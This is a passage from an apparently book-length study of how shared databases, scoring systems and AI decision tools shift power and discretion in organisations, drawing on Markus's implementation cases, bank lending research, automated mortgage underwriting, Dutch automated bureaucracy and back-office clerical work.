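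The strongest evidence against the first explanation is that an accountant who had helped design FIS and championed it at head office began to resist it after he moved to a divisional controller's office. The technical faults were serious. FIS was often out of action, and a week could pass before an accountant learned that a transaction had gone to an account that did not exist. But by 1978 the company had moved the system to a larger computer and made data entry simpler, so the complaints should have died down if these faults had been the main cause.

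The last row of the table is the weak point because, as LibreTexts acknowledges, Markus did not test the interaction theory directly, and rejecting two explanations does not establish a third. Workload could explain much of the same evidence. The divisional accountants did all the data entry and got little out of it, while the corporate accountants got consolidated accounts and automatic tax accounting. The designer who changed sides had moved from the office that received the benefits to one that did the work, so he might have objected to FIS without caring who had power over whom. The division that kept its ledgers is harder to explain this way, because it took on extra work to resist, but it may simply have distrusted the new figures.

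Markus also added the three explanations after she had first written up the case. In *The Legacy of "Power and Politics" in Disciplinary Discourse* (Hansen, Lyytinen and Markus, 2006), she recalls that the first version she submitted described the case without any theory, and that her editor, Rob Kling, suggested analysing it in the light of rival explanations. She therefore already knew what had happened when she wrote the predictions in the table. Hansen and colleagues also examined 307 publications that cite Markus's article and found that fewer than 5% engaged seriously with its central argument, so its fame does not mean that other researchers have repeatedly confirmed it.

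### Two plants and one system

The second company, JHM, is a better comparison because two of its plants received the same system and only one resisted it. *Implementation Politics* (Markus, 1981) describes how the Athens plant cast metal aircraft parts and the Capital City plant machined and finished them. Athens scrapped about 40% of its castings and often delivered late. It also didn't share information about its progress, so Capital City could do little but wait. In 1973 a new division manager took charge of both plants and began work on 3PA, a production planning and profit analysis system built on shared records of stock and unfinished work.

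Headquarters expected trouble from the Capital City plant, whose old manager had been so wary of headquarters that he hid the existence of some of his accounting reports. Capital City and Athens both had seats on the planning group, which met for two days a month for a year at a place halfway between the two plants. Capital City's staff took the lead, and their plant was using the first part of the system by early 1976. The Athens representatives hung back, even though the group had copied most of the design from a program Athens already used.

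Athens kept running its old program and entered data into the new one only to satisfy headquarters. When a stock count found an error, the plant corrected only the old records. Every six months or so, after complaints, its staff emptied the shared database and reloaded it. In early 1978 a programmer acting for the division rerouted the plant's entries so they went into the shared database first and then to the old programs. Athens still got its usual reports, and headquarters got its data. But the production controllers, who scheduled the work, did not start using 3PA's schedules until 1979, after headquarters had sent a troubleshooter and business had picked up.

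According to Markus, Capital City accepted the system because it would show how far behind Athens was. Capital City also had Oscar, who had been a production controller for twenty years and kept the plant's numbers in his head. He worried at first that salesmen would see what the plant could really make and ask for more than they needed. Then he realised they would see only what he typed in. He entered figures he knew were wrong to keep a reserve, which he called his "kitty". Athens had nobody in such a strong position, because a reorganisation in 1975 had divided its production controllers among four product lines.

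This comparison counts against another common explanation, that people resist systems they had no say in designing. That explanation would fit Golden Triangle, where the divisions had no say, but Athens was offered a say and barely used it. Markus suggests that people help design a system for much the same reason that they resist a finished one, which is that they think they can change the outcome.

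Her account of why Athens gave in is less convincing. She argues that the system had begun to give the production controllers power, because it helped them cope with uncertainty. A simpler explanation is that the controllers now had too many orders to schedule in their heads, and those with the most products did use 3PA the most. If anything useful counts as a gain in power, her theory can explain any outcome. The rerouting in 1978 also supports the workload explanation, because it settled the quarrel over stock records by sparing Athens the double entry, even though headquarters could see more than before. But Athens may have had no way to stop the rerouting.

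*Power and the Design and Implementation of Accounting and Control Systems* (Markus and Pfeffer, 1981) discusses two further cases. An English bank computerised its branches' bookkeeping, and the branch managers said that their jobs had not changed. As the power explanation predicts, the bank met no resistance. At a teaching hospital, however, a system called HYDRA compared heart patients with earlier cases and predicted how they would do with medical or surgical treatment. The junior doctors balked at requesting the predictions until they were offered a small payment for each one. Markus and Pfeffer attribute this to a clash between statistical reasoning and the doctors' belief that every patient is unique. Nobody had taken the doctors' records away, so people can have other reasons to resist.

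### Administrators, dictionaries and the politics of data

Departments that share records also have to agree on what the records mean. Suppose one of the wholesaler's branches takes £100,000 of orders in March and receives £60,000 in payments. The sales department has always counted orders as sales, and the accounts department has counted payments. If the shared database has a single figure for "March sales", somebody must choose between them. If the branch manager's bonus starts at £75,000 of sales, that choice decides whether the manager gets it.

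Bergin and Haigh trace a job and a tool for handling such problems, the database administrator and the data dictionary, to the early years of the DBMS. The administrator looks after the shared database and typically controls who may read or change which records. The dictionary lists every item in the database with its meaning and format. At first, not every DBMS had dictionary software. In 1974 IBM's IMS had it, but the supplier of Total, the most widely installed of the six packages in a leading buyer's guide, was still developing it. Some organisations also adopted a standard DBMS and required any unit that wanted a different one to give compelling reasons and get formal approval.

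An administrator may have no formal authority over the sales department but still have real control over how its performance looks. The idea behind the job also changed what departments could reasonably refuse. Bergin and Haigh describe the DBMS of the 1970s as the symbol of a movement to raise the status of computing and to treat data as a resource of the whole company. If the data belong to the company, a division that keeps its figures to itself is being obstructive, not just managing its own records.

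Keen (1980) wrote in *Information Systems and Organizational Change* that building a database is sometimes "equivalent to a declaration of war". He advised designers to find out who owns the data, who shares them, and how people expect a change to affect their influence and the way others judge their work. He also warned that skilled opponents rarely say no. In one American state, teachers' unions opposed the measures of teachers' performance that a new law required. The state's education department sided with the unions, but instead of objecting, it proposed six comprehensive programmes and held about thirty public meetings called "The Search for Consensus". The meetings produced 44 separate measures, and the scheme failed.

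Keen accepted that the opponents of a system may be right, since many innovations are bad ideas. He recommended putting a senior "fixer" in charge, with the authority to negotiate between departments. Headquarters also called the troubleshooter it sent to Athens a "fixer", but that person worked for one of the parties to the dispute. A fixer who answers to the department that wants the data is more likely to enforce a design than to negotiate one.

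Similar disputes occurred in government. Keen cites Kenneth Laudon's research on American local government, where police agencies protected their data from mayors and budget offices. Kenneth Kraemer, William Dutton and colleagues, who also studied local government, found that computing tended to strengthen those already in control, as one would expect if the people in control choose the systems. Golden Triangle fits this pattern less well, because its corporate accounting department was fairly new and had little authority over the divisions. It gained power because it ran the project and could redesign the package.

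### Databases for everybody

Other people hoped that databases would spread power to ordinary users, an idea that Driscoll (2012), in *From Punched Cards to "Big Data"*, calls "database populism". In the 1970s a team at IBM designed SQL, a language for querying relational databases, so that people who could not program could find answers themselves. A request in SQL for flights from Boston to Los Angeles reads almost like an English sentence, and the linguist Phyllis Reisner tested the language to help make it easier to use. During the 1980s, cheap personal computers let individuals and small firms build their own databases.

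Computer hobbyists thought that this experience would also make people more critical of large databases. In a 1970s lesson, the magazine editor David Ahl had beginners program a small census of their class. He asked whether they would want their classmates to see their answers, and whether the teacher should lock the answers up or burn them. Burning the answers would mean the class could never combine its results with another class's. The beginners had to weigh privacy against usefulness, as the designers of a national census do.

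The hope was only partly fulfilled. Many newcomers found SQL too confusing and relied on librarians or simple menus, and in the 1990s personal databases lost ground to spreadsheets and the internet. Driscoll also points out that menus and online services opened up large collections of data while hiding how they worked. Being able to search somebody else's database doesn't give you control over it. A salesman who can query the wholesaler's database can find out which builders are behind with their payments, but he can't add a field for "has promised to pay in April" unless the administrator agrees. Access alone can still be very useful, as it was to Capital City once it could see how far Athens had got.

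### Who sets up the AI

Somebody holds each of these positions for an AI decision tool as well, though often under a different job title.

| What there is to control | With a shared database | With an AI decision tool |
|---|---|---|
| The contents | Whoever enters the records | Whoever chooses the records and documents the tool draws on |
| The meanings | Whoever writes the data dictionary | Whoever writes the tool's instructions |
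| The permissions | The database administrator | Whoever decides which staff may use the tool, and what it may do unsupervised |
| The history | Whoever can look up past entries | Whoever can read the log of questions and answers |
| The software | The firm, once it has installed a package | Often an outside supplier, which can replace the model |

Suppose the wholesaler gives its branches a tool that recommends credit limits. Someone at head office adds a line to the tool's instructions telling it to treat builders who have traded for less than two years as high risk. In a town full of new firms, the typical recommendation falls from £5,000 to £2,000. The branch manager sees the lower figures but can't tell whether they come from the instructions, the customers' records or the model. Driscoll describes a similar public dispute from 2011, when Occupy Wall Street supporters accused Twitter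 of censorship because their hashtag never appeared on its trending topics list. The method behind the list was secret, so they could not show whether somebody had intervened or the system was working as designed.

Golden Triangle's divisions could dispute the FIS figures by comparing them with their own ledgers, but the branch manager has no equivalent record to check a recommended credit limit against. To challenge the limit, the manager would need to read the tool's instructions and see which records it used, or rerun the case with one detail changed. The firm would have to choose to allow this, and the people who wrote the instructions may prefer not to have them questioned.

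Once Golden Triangle had bought its package, its own staff could modify it, and the supplier had no say in what the reports contained. By contrast, a supplier that hosts an AI model can change the recommendations by releasing a new version, even if the wholesaler's instructions and records stay the same. Depending on the contract, it may also keep the logs. The wholesaler could run a model on its own machines instead, or test each new version on old credit applications before adopting it. Both options need skilled staff, who would then be in much the same position as a database administrator.

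The earlier cases also suggest how employees may respond. A branch manager who thinks head office reads the log could ask awkward questions through a personal AI account, much as the division at Golden Triangle kept its private ledgers. This would be worse for the firm than the ledgers were, because customer details would leave the company. Or the manager could do what Oscar did and control what goes into the tool. If the tool reads the notes that branches write about their customers, a line about a large contract starting in June may be enough to raise a builder's limit. This stops working once the tool takes its information straight from bank feeds, emails and delivery records, because the manager then has much less to type in.

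If Kraemer and Dutton's finding carries over, the people who already run an organisation will usually set up its AI tools. But many of these tools take instructions in ordinary language, so a branch manager could write them without a programmer, which goes further than the designers of SQL had hoped. The wholesaler could let each branch write its own instructions for the same model, as Golden Triangle's original package would have let each division keep its own database.

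## Discretion when judgement is replaced by records and scores

The wholesaler's branch manager could get a builder a higher credit limit by typing a note about a contract that starts in June. Banks face a similar problem with every small loan, because only some of what their staff know about a borrower fits easily into a database. The closest precedent for AI decision tools is the experience of lenders, employers and public offices, which have spent decades turning records into scores and rules and using them for decisions that staff used to make.

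### One loan application

Suppose a builder asks her bank for £40,000 to hire two more plumbers. Her accounts show a profit of £30,000 last year, and her credit record shows two late payments. The loan officer has dealt with her for eight years. He knows that she paid late because a client went bankrupt, and that she sold her own van to pay her suppliers. He thinks she is honest and careful.

The profit and the late payments are hard information, since anyone at head office can look them up and get the same answer. The officer's opinion of her is soft information, because it depends on his judgement and nobody else can check it. Writing "honest" on the form doesn't make his opinion hard information, because an officer who merely wanted to make the loan would write the same thing.

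Some of what he knows can be documented but may still not affect the score. The client's bankruptcy is on the public record, so he could attach the notice to the application. But if the bank's score counts late payments and has no field for their cause, she will get the same score as a builder who paid late out of carelessness.

### Why staff stop gathering what they cannot pass on

The economist Jeremy Stein used this distinction to explain why large banks lend less to small firms. When two banks merge, the combined bank tends to cut its small-business lending, including loans that were on average profitable. *Information Production and Capital Allocation* (Stein, 2000; published in the Journal of Finance in 2002) gives the example of a loan officer in Little Rock, Arkansas. If he runs his own small bank, he knows he will have money to lend, so he has good reason to find out which local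 firms are sound. If he works for a large bank, his superiors may decide prospects are better in Tulsa and move the money there. He can't prove to them what he has learned about Little Rock, so he expects his work to be wasted and does less of it.

In the model, each of two officers has two units of money and two applicants, and each applicant is equally likely to be good or bad. For example, suppose a good applicant returns 10 on one unit and 16 on two, while a bad one returns 2 on one unit.

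| | Expected return from both offices |
|---|---|
| The officers know nothing and lend one unit to each applicant | 24 |
| Each officer knows his own applicants and keeps his two units | 28 |
| Somebody knows all four applicants and can move money between offices | 29 |

Knowing the applicants adds 4, and being able to move the money adds only 1 more. If a head office takes control of the money and this discourages its officers from investigating, it could lose more than it gains. Moving money would be worth more with many offices instead of two.

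Hard information reverses the result. If the officer can prove that his applicants are good, he can win money for Little Rock at Tulsa's expense, so he may investigate more than he would in a bank of his own. Stein's model differs here from Aghion and Tirole's, in which a subordinate who may be overruled loses motivation whatever the kind of information. This reversal also explains why large banks do well in mortgages and credit cards, where lenders can decide most cases from tax returns and payment records.

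Stein adds that officers who can harden information by writing reports will write too many of them. They may work as hard as before but spend their time on documents instead of getting to know borrowers. Stein assumes that officers want as much money as possible to lend and don't respond to pay. A real bank could keep some of them investigating by rewarding them for loans that perform well.

### Distance and layers in two banks

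*Estimating the Effect of Hierarchies on Information Use* (Liberti and Mian, 2008) tested whether soft information loses influence as it moves up a bank's hierarchy. The study used the files of all 424 corporate borrowers of a multinational bank in Argentina in 1998. For every company, loan officers collected financial ratios from audited accounts and gave their own grades, from 1 to 7, for qualities such as the professionalism of its managers. The officers approved about 27% of the loans themselves. The rest went to one of four higher levels, which the bank's credit manual determined before the officer began investigating.

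At the three highest approval levels, the amount of credit depended more on the accounts and less on the officer's grades. An increase of a hundredth of a standard deviation in a company's financial score was associated with an increase in credit about 0.8 percentage points larger at these levels than at lower ones. For the officer's grades, the increase in credit was about 0.7 percentage points smaller. The pattern held when Liberti and Mian compared only companies assessed by the same officer, so it did not result from better officers handling the loans approved at lower levels.

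The change came suddenly, between the second and third levels. Second-level approvers always worked in the same branch as the officer, while most third-level approvers worked elsewhere. Of the 54 loans approved at the third level, 17 were approved in the officer's own branch, and in those cases his grades kept much more of their weight. Grades also lost less weight if the officer had been with the bank for at least seven years. Both results suggest that approvers rely on a grade when they know the person who gave it. A manager in the same branch can ask the officer what "professional" means in this case, and may remember how his earlier judgements turned out.

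Liberti and Mian found no systematic difference in later defaults or profits between companies approved at high and low levels of the bank. The bank used its officers' knowledge less when decisions were made further from them, but it is not clear that it lent any worse as a result. Argentina's economic crisis in 2001 makes the later defaults hard to interpret.

A bank in India provides stronger evidence of harm. It promoted a branch to a higher grade once its deposits and loans had stayed above a threshold for eight quarters in a row. The promoted branch got a more senior manager and an extra layer of management. *How Organizational Hierarchy Affects Information Production* (Skrastins and Vig, 2019) used data on roughly 2,000 branches to compare promoted branches with others in the same district and quarter. It looked at loans small enough that the lowest layer could approve them both before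 and after the promotion.

New lending of this kind fell by 9.9%, the average loan by 5.4% and the number of small borrowers by 4.5%. Late payment was 30% higher and returns were 15% lower. Loan sizes also became more uniform, as one would expect if the branch had become worse at telling borrowers apart. The branch could now approve larger loans itself instead of sending them to a regional office, and these increased, but not by enough to make up for the losses on small ones.

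Only the Indian study found worse loans, perhaps because the two banks had different kinds of customers. A large company has audited accounts, so an approver who ignores the officer's opinion still has plenty of other information, but for a small loan to a shopkeeper, the approver may have little besides that opinion. The extra layer of approval did much less damage in Indian states where more people reported paying bribes for banking services, probably because a second reviewer made it harder to approve loans in exchange for bribes.

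### How mortgage underwriting became automatic

Unlike either bank, American mortgage lenders replaced their loan officers' judgement with a score in the 1990s. Until then, underwriters decided by hand whether each loan was safe enough to make. They followed guidelines set by lenders and by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders. The guidelines capped the loan as a share of the house's value, and capped monthly debt payments, typically at 36% of income. One major weakness often meant refusal, according to Credit Slips' *Automated Underwriting* (2006). In borderline cases, the underwriter judged whether, say, a large deposit made up for a low income.

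*Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit* (Foote, Loewenstein and Willen, 2018) describes two ways the industry tried to computerise underwriting. In the first, firms interviewed or watched expert underwriters and tried to program their reasoning. The programs were fast and consistent, but by 1995 people in the industry doubted their accuracy, because nobody had checked whether the experts were right. Mortgage defaults are rare, so an underwriter sees too few of them to learn which weaknesses in an application matter most.

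Other firms collected the records of thousands of past loans and estimated which features were associated with default. The borrower's credit history and stake in the house predicted default well, but the ratio of payments to income added little, probably because people default after losing a job or falling ill. Someone who loses their whole income can't pay, even if the payments were comfortable when they took out the loan.

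Freddie Mac built these findings into Loan Prospector, a system it piloted with lenders in 1994 and released in 1995. A lender typed in the details of the borrower and the loan, and the system returned one of two answers for most ordinary loans. "Accept" meant that Freddie Mac would buy the loan without further analysis. "Caution" meant that a human underwriter had to review the file, and the underwriter could still find the loan eligible. People therefore kept their discretion mainly over doubtful cases, where they used it to approve loans marked "Caution", and nobody had to look for hidden problems in the loans marked "Accept".

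A 1996 article by two supporters of the system gives the example of Louise Beyler, a self-employed woman in Georgia who earned $19,000 a year and wanted to buy a $105,500 home. The payments would take nearly 45% of her income, and many lenders would have refused her. The system helped get her approved in three days.

### What the scores achieved

Freddie Mac ended up comparing human underwriters with a statistical scorecard after its inspectors questioned about 1,000 loans it had bought. Staff used the one-page scorecard to rate 700 of the loans in a few hours, and underwriters spent six months reviewing all of them. Both methods passed about half the loans, but not the same half. Over the next three years, loans that failed the scorecard ended in foreclosure almost three times as often as those that passed. Loans that the underwriters rejected did about as well as the ones they approved.

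Freddie Mac later ran two versions of Loan Prospector on the same set of loans. In the table, a rate of 1 means that borrowers fell 90 days behind as often as in the whole sample.

| Who judged the loans | Share accepted | Rate of serious late payment among accepted loans |
|---|---|---|
| Human underwriters | 51.6% | 1.04 |
| Loan Prospector, 1995 version | 44.8% | About 0.2 |
| Loan Prospector, 2000 version | Over 87% | 0.70 |

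The 1995 version's ratings differed from the underwriters' on about 48% of the loans, roughly what tossing a coin would produce. This is strong evidence that the underwriters could not weigh up a file well. It is much weaker evidence about soft information, because they were reviewing the paperwork on loans that other people had made and had probably never met the borrowers. The test compared two ways of using hard information, and did not include anyone like a loan officer who had known Louise Beyler for years.

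The table also shows that better prediction does not necessarily lead to fewer defaults. As Freddie Mac gained confidence in the system, it used the improvement to accept far more loans, and the accepted loans became riskier than those the 1995 version had approved.

The gain in speed was modest. *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025) compared early users of Loan Prospector with similar lenders that had not adopted such a system. The early users closed loans 3.6 days sooner and refused applications 11.3 days sooner. According to Foote and colleagues, typical closing times for refinancing fell much further over the decade, from about two months to under 30 working days. By 2018 they were back up to about 50 days, after regulators tightened the rules, although lenders still used the software.

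Savings were slow to appear too. An approval from Loan Prospector cost about $400 in 1995, and one lender said that using the system did not seem to save anything after fees. In early 1997, lenders put fewer than a quarter of eligible loans through the two companies' systems. Many more lenders started using them because of a refinancing boom the next year, when underwriters were scarce.

Johnson and Tzur-Ilan could separate the effects of automation and the new rules because the first version of Fannie Mae's rival system, Desktop Underwriter, mostly automated the old manual guidelines. Lenders that chose Loan Prospector increased their share of loans worth more than two and a half times the borrower's income by about two percentage points, from an average of 22%. House prices also rose faster in areas where those lenders did more business. Foote and colleagues had concluded that there was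 no large effect on prices, partly because prices in poorer areas did not rise faster than elsewhere in the late 1990s. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan reply that borrowing increased at all income levels, so prices need not have risen faster in poorer areas. In both accounts, the new rules mattered more than the time saved by automation.

### From the counter to the system designer

Public offices went through a similar change, but their decisions have to follow the law, and a citizen refused a grant can't apply to a competitor. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes this change in the Dutch student grants office, where officials once had great freedom. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, telephoned students to ask how they were getting on, and gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of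 department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for their own education.

In the mid-1960s the office began using computers to store details and print decisions. Automating one step meant standardising the step before it. To print standard letters, for example, the office had to define standard categories of decision, and then the information needed to assign each student to one. By the early 1980s, officials were still responsible for each decision, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's proposed decision. A 1986 law set out the assessment in detail. From then on, staff typed in forms, and a person considered an application only if the student objected.

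Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion had moved to the system's designers, who had to turn the law's general terms into exact instructions. The designers' rule for travel expenses, for instance, applied to every student it covered until a court rejected their reading of the law. A designer who misreads the law therefore harms more people than an official who misreads it at one counter. But the designer's mistake is also easier to find and correct, because the same rule produced all the decisions.

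In the Netherlands, registering a birth automatically starts an application for child benefit, and a computer decided 77% of cases in 2014, according to *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020). If a child was born abroad, an official usually takes over, because the records may not be available digitally or the law may be too complicated to program. The designers foresaw that such cases would need judgement and assigned them to officials. The officials still have some discretion, but the designers choose which cases they see.

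Suppose that a mother leaves home and her 15-year-old daughter moves in with a grandmother, but nobody updates the register. The designers did not think of this case, and the data is complete and shows no sign of fraud, so the computer goes on paying the mother. The designers can't exercise discretion over a case they don't know exists, and no official is exercising it either. Discretion returns only if the grandmother knows she can complain and does so. Even then, the mistake may be hard to correct. Zouridis and colleagues found that past decisions were difficult to change in the systems they studied, and that staff could sometimes only attach a note to a wrong entry. Other agencies may already have used that entry to calculate further payments.

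Discretion can disappear as well as move. Dutch traffic fines are an example. Before 1990, a driver who could show that a road sign was missing might persuade the public prosecutor to reduce the fine. After an automated system replaced this procedure, the law no longer allowed a reduction and the agency had no means of making one.

Front-line staff can also keep their discretion while it becomes harder for their superiors to see. Zouridis and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Jorna and Wagenaar, which found that staff in automated offices still interpreted cases and made choices. Their superiors were less aware of this because they now received reports from the system instead of talking to staff. An official who can choose which category a family's situation fits into may still be deciding the case.

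The old discretion had faults, as the sewing rule shows. Bovens and Zouridis cite research in which decisions became legally sounder when officials had the full support of expert systems. *Digital Discretion*, a review of research, concludes that such systems can strengthen ethical and democratic values while weakening professional and relational ones. Students were treated more equally, but an official no longer rang to ask about their studies.

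### When staff overrule the score

Many organisations try to keep the benefits of both scores and judgement by giving staff a score and letting them overrule it. Whether this works depends on why staff overrule the score. They may know something it leaves out, or they may be mistaken or prejudiced.

*Discretion in Hiring* (2018), by Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li, used data from 15 firms that hired people for low-skilled service jobs. The firms introduced a test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still choose whom to hire. Workers hired after the test was introduced stayed about 15% longer. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one was available. Among managers with similar pools of applicants, those who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner. Green applicants whom a manager passed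 over and later hired also tended to stay longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them.

If managers had mostly been using good private information, the people they hired against the test's recommendation should have done better than it predicted. The finding is persuasive for jobs like these, where replacing people who leave is expensive. But a manager may have wanted someone who was good with customers, even if that person would leave sooner. The result is also an average, so a few managers may have overruled the test wisely.

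Research on American bail decisions supports this last point. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, but the other 10% did better. A rule against overriding would have improved most judges' decisions but prevented the best judges from using what they knew. An organisation that records overrides and their results could instead give more discretion to the people who use it well.

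It is hard to compile a full record of how well a loan officer's judgement compares with a credit score. The bank eventually learns whether he was right to lend to someone the score would have refused, but not whether he was right to refuse someone the score would have accepted. If it judges him only by the loans he made, it will overlook the good borrowers he turned away. It could find out more by occasionally making a small loan that he had advised against.

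A low override rate doesn't prove that a tool is good either. The Dutch officials who pressed the button almost never disagreed with the computer, and by then they had little reason to look for grounds to disagree. An organisation could test whether staff still use their judgement by mixing a few deliberately wrong recommendations into their work, with a safeguard to stop the errors taking effect, and seeing how many people notice.

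### Central control by statistics

In *The Judgment Deficit* (Harvard Business Review, 2010), the business scholar Amar Bhidé objected to the whole shift from judgement to scores, arguing that statistical models had created a new form of central control. He thought that lenders who relied on a few remote measures were ignoring the local knowledge that Hayek had defended against central planners, and that this had contributed to the financial crisis.

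American mortgages fit part of this description well. Two companies wrote the rules and kept them secret, and thousands of lenders applied them. By 2023, about two-thirds of new mortgages went through the two companies' systems. Any change in the rules reaches all of these lenders at once. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan found that house prices moved more closely together in counties linked by lenders that used the same system, as one would expect if those lenders were loosening and tightening credit at the same time. If a shared model underestimates a risk, every lender that relies on it does too, whereas many of the mistakes made by a thousand loan officers will be different ones.

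But manual underwriters already worked under central rules, so the models did not replace free local judgement. The main obstacle for Louise Beyler was the old limit on payments relative to income, not a loan officer's assessment of her. That limit was cruder than the statistical system, which could take more of her circumstances into account because it let a strength in one area offset a weakness in another.

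Local decision-makers also have their own interests and prejudices. Their discretion led to the sewing rule for the Dutch students and a demand for a bribe from some Indian borrowers. A score does not depend on who arrives by car, but it can still reflect prejudice in the records behind it. Foote and colleagues therefore claim that automated lending is racially unbiased only to the extent that the information used is racially neutral.

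Bhidé's objection is most convincing where local facts matter a lot but seldom reach the records, as with small firms, and where many organisations share one model. It is least convincing where staff work from the same file as the computer. The Freddie Mac underwriters had no local facts to add to the file, and the model assessed it more accurately than they did.

### Can language models harden soft information?

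Bhidé assumes that the central model works from a few numbers. A language model can also read the loan officer's notes, eight years of emails and a transcript of the builder's last telephone call. It could find the client's bankruptcy, which the old score had no field for, and connect it with the late payments. Head office would then have much of what only the officer used to know.

The process started before language models. Stein noted in 2000 that credit scoring and firms that collect business data were already hardening information about small companies. But the Argentine bank gives a reason to doubt that reading information better is enough. Its officers recorded their opinions as grades from 1 to 7, each with a written definition, and distant approvers still gave those grades less weight. The approvers understood the grades but did not know how far to trust the officers who gave them.

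A language model that summarises the officer's note has the same difficulty. The summary can include his opinion that the builder is honest, but the model can't determine whether he is right or just wants to make the loan. However, anyone can check a transcript of what the builder said, or a bank statement that the model finds attached to an old email. Language models can therefore harden facts that were always checkable but too expensive to collect, while an opinion stays soft to the extent that the person who gave it is unreliable.

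A bank might do better by checking each officer's past notes against whether the borrowers repaid. If the borrowers an officer called honest nearly always repaid, even when their scores were poor, the model could give his opinion more weight. The approvers in Argentina seem to have done the same with officers they had known for years. But defaults are rare, so it might take a very long time to learn how good any one officer's judgement is.

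Officers would also change what they write once they knew that the notes affected lending. Stein's model predicts that they would spend more time on notes and less on borrowers, and they could use a language model to write the notes. A bank that wanted to test the idea should therefore let the notes count towards decisions on new loans in some branches, chosen at random, and see whether its predictions of default stay as accurate after a year or two. Checking whether old notes improve the predictions is not enough, because the officers who wrote them did not expect a machine to read them.

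Borrowers may change their behaviour too. The builder told her loan officer about selling the van because she had known him for eight years. If she knew the bank would record the conversation and use it to score her, she might mention only what would help her get the loan.

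## Clerical and professional work: jobs, skills and monitoring

When an office adopts computers, the number of jobs, the mix of tasks, the skill a job requires and the degree of monitoring can each change without the others, though arguments about the effects often treat them as one change. A bank that feeds its loan officers' notes into a model, for example, may keep the same number of officers but change their daily tasks, rely less on their judgement and read far more of what they write.

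Suppose four clerks at the plumbing wholesaler match builders' payments to invoices, and the firm buys software that matches most of them automatically. If one clerk retires and the firm doesn't replace her, the number of jobs falls. The other three now spend their time on disputed invoices, so their tasks change. They need more skill than before if they settle the disputes, but less if they only label them and pass them to a manager. Either way, the firm can choose whether the software counts how many disputes each clerk closes in an hour.

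### Fewer clerks than there might have been

The number of clerks employed in the United States rose from about 5 million in 1940 to about 20 million in 1980, even as businesses began using computers. As with the boom in middle managers, though, this growth does not show what effect computers had. Osterman (1986), in *The Impact of Computers on the Employment of Clerks and Managers*, used a national survey of computer installations by industry to study that effect. He found that computers substantially reduced the employment of both clerks and managers between 1972 and 1978. The losses were largest in the first few years, and employment in both groups then rose again.

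Osterman attributes the recovery to firms reorganising after they computerise, which creates new coordination work. The wholesaler, for example, might use its shared stock records to start moving boilers between branches instead of ordering more. Somebody then has to arrange the transfers, chase the ones that go missing and decide which branch gets the last boiler. The timing fits this explanation, but it would also fit another that Osterman considers, in which computers lower a firm's costs, so it sells more and hires more clerks. The recovery was incomplete, since the net effect over the six years was still a loss.

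In 1986 Hunt and Hunt found no persuasive evidence that automation had significantly reduced the number of clerical jobs, and they thought forecasts of decline relied on exaggerated claims about what the technology could do. This need not contradict Osterman's conclusion, because Osterman was estimating the difference computers made, not whether the total had fallen. Hunt and Hunt did not expect clerical employment to grow much further, and they thought routine back-office jobs would be the first to go.

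### Two floors of one bank

In *Upstairs, Downstairs*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2002) studied the back office of a large American bank they called Cabot. In 1994 the bank began photographing cheques as they went through its sorting machine. It stored the images on a central computer, so staff in two departments could view the same cheque at the same time. Software also read the amounts, succeeding with about 57% of the cheques by 1999.

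The downstairs department processed ordinary deposits. In 1988 it needed 67 people to handle a million cheques a night, and ten years later it needed 53 for the same number. Its staff still grew from 67 to 148 because the bank had bought other banks and was handling 2.8 million cheques a night, so the growth is not evidence that computers create clerical jobs.

Before the change, a "proof machine operator" downstairs processed a whole package of cheques from a customer such as a supermarket. She removed the staples, keyed in the amounts, added them up, and looked for the mistake if the total did not match the deposit slip. Afterwards, one worker removed staples, another typed the amounts that the software couldn't read, and an "image balancer" looked for mistakes.

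The upstairs department dealt with the 3% or so of cheques that had problems, and there the bank did the reverse. Before the reorganisation, each clerk handled one kind of problem, such as overdrafts, stopped cheques or doubtful signatures. A customer short of cash might write several cheques and then stop them, which could send the same cheque to three clerks. Each clerk had to find it in a large box of paper, none of them saw all the problems together, and the bank sometimes charged the customer two fees by mistake. After the reorganisation, one clerk dealt with every problem on a given account.

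| | Downstairs: deposits | Upstairs: problem cheques |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs before | One broad job | Several narrow jobs |
| Jobs after | Several narrow jobs | One broad job |
| Staff for the same volume of work | From 67 to 53 | From 650 to 470 |
| Hourly pay before, in 1998 dollars | $10.03 | $10.64 |
| Hourly pay after | $9.51 for removing staples, $11.00 for balancing, up to $13.50 for the fastest typists | $13.50 on average |

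The pay rise upstairs may be smaller than it looks, because the earlier figure excludes the fifth of the staff whom the bank classed as working independently or supervising others, while the later figure appears to include them. Still, the bank moved most of the clerks up a pay grade after they completed 80 hours of training.

The same technology divided one job and joined up others because the jobs differed in how closely their tasks were connected. Autor and colleagues suspect that the bank had originally given each operator downstairs a whole package because passing paper from desk to desk was slow. Once anyone could call up an image, that reason disappeared, and it became cheaper to have people specialise. Specialising worked because the tasks downstairs had little to do with one another, since knowing how to remove staples does not help anyone find an error in a total. Upstairs, the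 tasks were closely connected. For example, a clerk who saw an order to stop a cheque could guess that a mistaken overdraft charge was on its way.

The managers also made different choices. Downstairs, they adopted the equipment vendor's standard template. Upstairs, the vice-president wanted "fewer people doing more work in more interesting jobs", and his managers asked the clerks what annoyed them about their work. The clerks proposed organising it by customer. Some other banks with the same technology kept the narrow jobs, so imaging alone did not determine how jobs were designed. The bank began reorganising the upstairs department before the images were available. The reorganisation alone reduced the staff from 650 to 530, and imaging accounted for the remaining 60 job cuts.

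### Do computers strip work of skill?

In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Harry Braverman argued that capitalism drives managers to keep tightening their control over workers to cut the cost of labour. One way is to divide a skilled job into simple tasks that cheaper workers can do and managers can easily check. On this view, computers break up office jobs in this way, as the assembly line did factory jobs.

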